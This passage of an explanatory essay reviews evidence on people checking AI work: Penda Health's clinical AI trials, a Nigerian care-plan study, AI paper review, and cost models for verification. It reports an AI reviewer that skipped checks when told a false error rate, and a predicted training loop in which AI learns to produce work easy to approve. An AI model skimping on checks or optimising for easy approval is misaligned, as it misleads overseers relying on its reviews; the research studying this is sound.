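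The detection rate now depends on the share of errors the AI flags and the share of those flags the person acts on. False alarms reduce the second share if they lead people to dismiss warnings. Automation bias can also return if people act on false alarms and spoil correct work. The AI's check may not be independent, because the AI has to see the draft. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's analysis leaned towards the diagnoses that physicians had given it.

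### From a button to a traffic light

The best evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have about three years of training and are not physicians, see most patients. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. Clinicians could press a button to get a second opinion on their notes from an OpenAI model.

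*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that use of this version reached about 60%. In interviews, clinicians said they might skip the tool when a case seemed familiar. Any check that people have to ask for has this weakness, because they are least likely to ask when they are confidently wrong.

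Clinicians who did ask the AI often didn't act on its reply. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits where clinicians had used the button. The AI's reply addressed all or most of the problems in the notes in 97% of visits, but clinicians changed nothing in response in 62%. The reviewers saw a safety risk in the original notes of 547 visits, and the AI's advice reduced the risk in only 118 of them.

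The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 of them, more than half. The good advice reduced only about a fifth of the risks. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, since removing a risk can take more work than adding a suggested drug. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with an automatic check. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the AI reads everything entered so far. A green tick means it found no problems. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore, and a red warning pops up and stays until the clinician acknowledges it.

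Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool flagged his raised heart rate and recommended checking his heart. Njeri did, and heard a sign of a congenital defect that a specialist later confirmed. She finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time.

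Penda had to adjust the tool to reduce false alarms. In early tests, it gave red warnings for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians there would not normally fill. Acknowledging one warning could also set off another before the clinician had finished typing.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the automatic version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits and had 108 physicians rate the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers March and April 2025, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the reported reductions.

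| Kind of error | Visits with an error, without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The reductions are worthwhile, but about half the visits still had a treatment error. OpenAI funded the study, and some of the researchers worked there.

The check ran automatically, but clinicians did not always act on it. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as a comparison group whose notes the AI checked without showing them the warnings. In that first month, the tool did not significantly reduce diagnostic or treatment errors. Penda then made the alerts faster, coached clinicians and told each of them how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among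 clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

The study offers some reassurance about the risk that people will rely on the AI to catch their mistakes. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red for at least one part of the record fell from 45% to 35%, while it hardly changed among the others. The clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid some errors, or at least to write notes that didn't trigger a warning. But the study lasted only 11 weeks and didn't test how they would manage if the tool were taken away.

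A green tick was also weak evidence that the treatment was right. The physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the AI's last response on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. Some of the mismatches between the AI and the physicians may be the physicians' mistakes, because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

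The extra checking took time. Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, and those without it spent 13.0.

### Better notes but no clear change for patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether the automatic version helped patients. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

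Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with the tool, but the true effect could be anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

The direction of the difference probably changed because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. Clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients at one clinic but 90 of the 675 at another. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where those clinicians saw most of their patients, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. Either way, the difference was not significant.

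A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and gave better ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians who had the tool. But clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a better note doesn't prove that the patient received better care. Antibiotic prescribing for fever and treatment of high blood pressure did not improve significantly in the trial.

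Reducing errors can barely change a rare outcome, because most errors don't lead to it. In the earlier study, about 57 in 100 visits without the tool had a treatment error, but only 2 in 100 control patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Even if every failure came from an error, only 2 of the 57 errors, or 3.5%, led to one. The tool prevented about 7 treatment errors per 100 visits. If those were as likely as the average error to cause a failure, preventing them would lower the failure rate by about 0.25 percentage points (7 × 3.5%), from 2% to 1.75%.

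In a group of 4,700 patients, that means about 12 fewer failures, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. The real benefit could be smaller, because some failures are unrelated to the clinician, or larger, if the warnings prevent the most dangerous errors.

Agweyu and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.75% would take about 139,000 patients, calculated by the same method. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need that same number to detect a meaningful difference. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely, but provides little evidence about whether there is a modest one.

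A benefit might also not show for other reasons. Many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up by themselves, as one of the researchers points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Two weeks is too short to see most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure. Because the trial began four days after the earlier study ended, some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool.

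Clinicians still didn't act on many of the warnings. The panel examined 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% fully and 57% partly, and ignored 23%. The panel thought their choice was justified in only 28% of cases.

### Asking physicians who met the patient

The physicians who rated Penda's notes had not met the patients. If a clinician never asked about a symptom, neither the AI nor the physicians could tell from the notes what the patient would have said.

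In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested language model feedback on care plans at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers examined 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. They then received feedback from the model and could revise their plans. Next, a physician examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The health workers' plans did not affect anyone's care.

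The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the revised plans were better by less than one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from 38% to about 36%, but the revised plans also included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

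For 59 patients, physicians from a university and its teaching hospital also rated the plans, using only the written records. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones. The physicians who had met these patients saw no significant improvement. The two groups disagreed partly about high blood pressure, where the university physicians expected more benefit from the extra treatment the AI had recommended. The university physicians had more training and may have been right, but the result shows that an AI checker can look more useful to physicians who read only the notes than to those who have seen the patient.

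The results for laboratory testing were also mixed. After the AI's feedback, health workers ordered fewer tests that came back negative for malaria, but more that came back negative for anaemia and urinary tract infections. Only one of the 27 anaemia tests they added was positive.

The health workers wrote their own plans first, but they were still not good at judging the AI's criticism. The AI made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. About half would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and about a third would have moved it further away. The health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second. Another AI classified the recommendations, and the physician's plan was not always the best one.

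Abaluck and colleagues also gave the AI the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. The AI's advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. Missing information therefore explains only part of the weak result.

### Researchers who check their own papers

Researchers increasingly ask AI to review a paper before they submit it. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) examined whether AI would have warned authors about the problems that human reviewers later raised. Wu had Claude Opus 4.7 review 20 computer architecture papers with known human reviews, taking ten different roles for each paper.

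On average, the AI raised 85% of the human reviewers' concerns about a paper. Across all 20 papers, it raised 139 of the 145 concerns that Wu's system classed as major. But it made an average of 94 comments per paper, including 29 that matched nothing a human reviewer had written. Some of those 29 may have been valid, but the author still has to read them. Grouping similar comments and ranking the groups helped, because the top ten groups contained 56% of the human concerns the AI had found.

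These figures measure agreement with reviewers, not improvement in the papers. Claude also decided which comments matched and counted partial matches, so the figures may overstate agreement. Wu cites surveys from two 2026 conferences that offered authors an AI review before submission. In these surveys, 92.1% of participants found the feedback helpful, and 35.4% of theory-paper authors reported gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Those gaps are better evidence that drafts improved, but they were self-reported, and nobody compared the papers with similar ones that had no AI review.

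The mathematician Tim Gehrunger and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol search for counterexamples to the main theorems of mathematics papers posted online (*AI reviews are the new normal*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The model reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September 2026. Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found.

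The second figure represents only two papers. The earlier rate would have produced about eight, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but the comparison can't show that AI checks caused it. Gehrunger and colleagues did not compare papers whose authors had used an AI check with papers whose authors had not. More of the recent papers may contain AI-written arguments, and Gehrunger notes that errors in such arguments may be harder for a model to spot. The kinds of papers that people posted may also have changed.

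Even if authors did use AI checks, the fall could overstate the improvement. An author who checks a paper with GPT-6.1 Sol or a similar model removes errors that such a model can find. When the researchers later search the paper with GPT-6.1 Sol, they find far fewer errors, but the ones the model can't find remain. A fairer test would randomly offer some authors an AI check before posting, then have mathematicians look for errors in both groups' papers without knowing which group each paper came from.

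## When checking is worth its cost

People may soon stop doing a check in the office even if it worked in an experiment. In experiments, researchers tell participants to check, plant plenty of errors and often pay them for their time. An office worker checking a market report has other things to do and finds that most of what they check is right. If they miss a wrong figure, someone else may bear the loss.

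In the opinion piece *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), Georgia Tech engineer Karen Feigh uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy that checking takes. Writers generally know when they have finished, but checkers don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or when to stop looking. They have to correct any error they find and check again, and if they find none, they have little to show for the effort.

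Checking can take considerable time. In GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt at it. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that experts who review every attempt can therefore work at most 3.7 times as fast (404 ÷ 109), even if the AI works instantly and never makes a mistake.

### The break-even rule

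Suppose that a full check takes *C* minutes and finds any error in a draft, and that an error that escapes costs *L* minutes to put right later. If the chance of an error is *p*, skipping the check costs *p* × *L* minutes on average. The check therefore pays when

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Lijo's example is a brief with nine figures from company filings. Looking up each figure takes 3 minutes, so a full check takes 27. A wrong figure that reaches the client wastes 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking saves time overall if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of such briefs contain a wrong figure.

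The rule also applies to single claims. In the market report, 5% of the claims are wrong, so spending 3 minutes checking a claim saves time on average if an error in it would waste more than an hour. An error in the size of the market probably would, but an error in the year a competitor moved its head office probably wouldn't.

The 4.5% depends on several assumptions: the check catches every error and spoils nothing, repairs take no time, and the checker knows how often the AI is wrong. Repairs hardly matter here, since a 10-minute repair raises the threshold only to 4.6%. Missed errors matter much more. If the check catches a share *d* of errors, it pays when

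*p* > *C* ÷ (*d* × *L*)

A check that catches half the errors is worthwhile only if at least 9% of briefs contain errors, double the threshold for a check that catches every error. If it also introduces an error into 1% of sound briefs, the threshold rises to about 10.8%.

The rule also assumes that the same person bears both the checker's time and the client's loss. A checker who bears only a tenth of the loss would personally save time by skipping the check unless more than 45% of briefs contained an error (27/60). So people can have good reasons of their own to skip a check that would benefit their employer.

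### How long to keep looking

Most checks can stop partway through. Lijo models this with a formula from wartime research on naval searches. It assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, and that each minute of looking is equally likely to find it. If finding an error takes an average of κ minutes, the chance of having found it after *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

Another minute is worth spending while the expected saving is more than a minute. The expected saving is the chance that an error remains, times the chance of finding it in that minute (1/κ), times the loss avoided. With *R* for the time a repair takes, the checker should stop when the chance that an error remains has fallen to

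κ ÷ (*L* − *R*)

If κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 and an escaped error costs 600, that is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

This formula doesn't include the AI's error rate. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best check takes about 12 minutes, and if 1% do, it takes less than a minute. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. By this model, a better AI saves time but doesn't reduce missed errors until its own error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worth the time. Missed errors can also be reduced by making errors quicker to find, for example by linking each figure to its source.

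Misjudging the AI's error rate can waste a lot of time. Suppose more than 8.5% of drafts contain an error, but the checker believes the rate is a tenth of what it is. The checker saves about 12 minutes a draft but lets through ten times as many errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A checker who believes the rate is ten times what it is loses only 7 minutes. However, the model leaves out false corrections, so it understates the loss from being too suspicious.

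### An AI reviewer that checked everything or nothing

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI-written briefs of this kind against company filings. Each brief had either no error or one planted error. The first test compared several fixed numbers of lookups, using 25 faulty briefs for each.

| Lookups | Cost in minutes | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
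| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 3 | 32% |
| 3 | 9 | 48% |
| 9 | 27 | 100% |

The first of the nine lookups caught 32% of the errors, far more than a ninth, partly because the reviewer was good at choosing a suspicious figure. One lookup is therefore worthwhile when more than 1.6% of briefs contain an error (3 ÷ (0.32 × 600)). The other eight take 24 minutes and catch the remaining 68%, so they are worthwhile only when the error rate is above 5.9%. Between those two rates, one lookup is the best choice, though both thresholds are rough because each row has only 25 briefs.

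Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and the costs, and let it choose how many of the nine figures to look up. In 96% of 120 reviews, it looked up either none or all of them. When 2% of briefs contained an error, it looked up none in about three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it looked up all nine in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it always did.

Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of briefs contained an error when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. By the time values in its instructions, it saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors that got through. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified didn't help much; in 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% unverified and then checked nothing.

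In these tests, errors got through only because the reviewer had never opened a line that would expose them. Similarly, most of the programmers who missed silent defects had never run a test that could reveal them. But Lijo tested only one model and wrote the costs into its prompt, so we can infer little from the results about how people decide whether to check.

### When errors become rare

Visual search experiments give some idea of how well people catch rare errors. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

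Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed a much larger share of those cancers during normal screening than when they reviewed the same 100 cases together.

Fewer errors can escape even when people miss a larger share of them. In 1,000 of Wolfe's images, people would miss about 35 of 500 targets when targets are common and 3 of 10 when they are rare. But each check becomes less valuable. If *d* drops from 93% to 70%, the break-even point for Lijo's brief rises from 4.8% to 6.4% while errors become less common.

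*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before reporting one, but can tell targets from other things about as well as when targets are common. The higher threshold is partly sensible, because false corrections matter more when errors are rare. The studies showed signs of publication bias, so the average shift in threshold may be smaller than reported.

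Some misses have simpler causes. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people often respond too hastily when targets are rare, and can correct many of their misses if given the chance. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute misses mainly to wandering attention. An undo button would help with hasty responses, and shorter sessions might help people stay focused.

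All of these people were looking for something visible. A false growth figure in an AI draft looks just like a true one, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for someone checking that draft.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study closer to office work, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applications on the applicants' mathematical ability. Some worked with an AI that was right about 85% of the time, some with one that was right about 75% of the time, and others with a perfect AI or none. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was.

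Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI and followed its advice more often. They also scored lower on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often their decisions were right.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the original paper's tables that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. This result is often presented as a warning against AI that is too good, but recruiters with the better AI did about 11 points worse than if they had accepted all its advice. They must have overruled at least one in eight of its correct recommendations. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep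 them alert.

Collins also doubts that the difference between the two groups would replicate, because it only just reached statistical significance and the recruiters' instructions differed in wording as well as in the stated accuracy. The evidence that people put in less effort with a better AI is stronger than the evidence that this made their decisions worse. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, Dell'Acqua suggests designing tools that keep people engaged where they have something to add, rather than simply using worse AI.

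### Planting errors to keep checkers alert

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can make them more common by planting some. Airports in many countries do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-rays of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was planted, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take more training.

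Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor screeners. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones by having students search for letters on a screen. Adding trials that always contained a target improved detection of the real targets, from 68.0% to 75.6% in an experiment with 32 people, without a significant increase in false alarms.

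The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding real Ts but not real Os. Eye tracking suggested this was because they looked first at letters that resembled the usual planted target, not because they examined more letters. In a market report, planting only wrong figures might make people better at finding wrong figures but no better at noticing missing competitors.

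Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but these also increased false alarms. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

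Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting errors in the work of AI agents. If the person overseeing an agent misses the planted errors, the employer could give that person a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers might use the results to judge performance. People may also learn to catch the planted errors instead of the real ones. Someone also has to keep a list of what was planted, because a planted error left in the work does as much harm as a real one.

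### Losing the skill to check

Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who leave work to AI get less practice at it, so they become worse at judging the results. Future AI may then be trained on approvals from tired or unskilled people and learn to produce work that is easy to approve. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that following an agent through many steps is harder than judging a search result, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

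Their paper is a position paper, and the training loop is a prediction. Much of the evidence they cite is about people using AI to do a task, not people whose job is to check its work. The most direct evidence comes from medicine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a study of colonoscopies at several centres. After doctors began using AI to help find adenomas (growths that can become cancerous), they found adenomas in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so differences in patients or effort could explain part of the fall. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2026) also reports that, in a year-long study of cancer specialists, early gains from AI hid a loss of expertise.

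Gan and Gan built a model of an organisation whose staff work with an automated checker. A better checker gives the organisation less reason to pay for practice. In their example, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These figures are outputs of the model, not measurements. In the model, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors over the long run, 8.8% compared with 15.0%, because checker failures are uncommon.

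Some industries require practice for this reason. A licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. People who check AI drafts could regularly do some of the work without AI. Answering before they see the AI's draft would also give them some of this practice.

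### When to check less

Checking less can be the right response to better AI. In Lijo's tests, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs with no natural errors. The reviewer checked every line of 20 of them and corrected nothing. Having Haiku write and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

A person needs about 67 briefs in a row without an error to justify skipping the check. If the error rate were 4.5%, the break-even rate, a run that long would happen less than 5% of the time, so the person can be fairly confident that the actual rate is lower. The number of briefs needed is roughly 3 divided by the break-even rate, so it grows with the stakes. If an error wasted 100 hours instead of 10, the break-even rate would be 0.45%, and the person would need about 670 briefs without an error.

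The record applies only to the same kind of work by the same model, and someone who stops checking won't notice if an update makes the model worse. Fully checking one brief in ten, chosen at random, would take an average of 2.7 minutes per brief, averaged over all briefs. But it would reveal a problem slowly. If the error rate jumped to 10%, these checks would find only about one error in every 100 briefs, while about nine other briefs with errors went out to clients.
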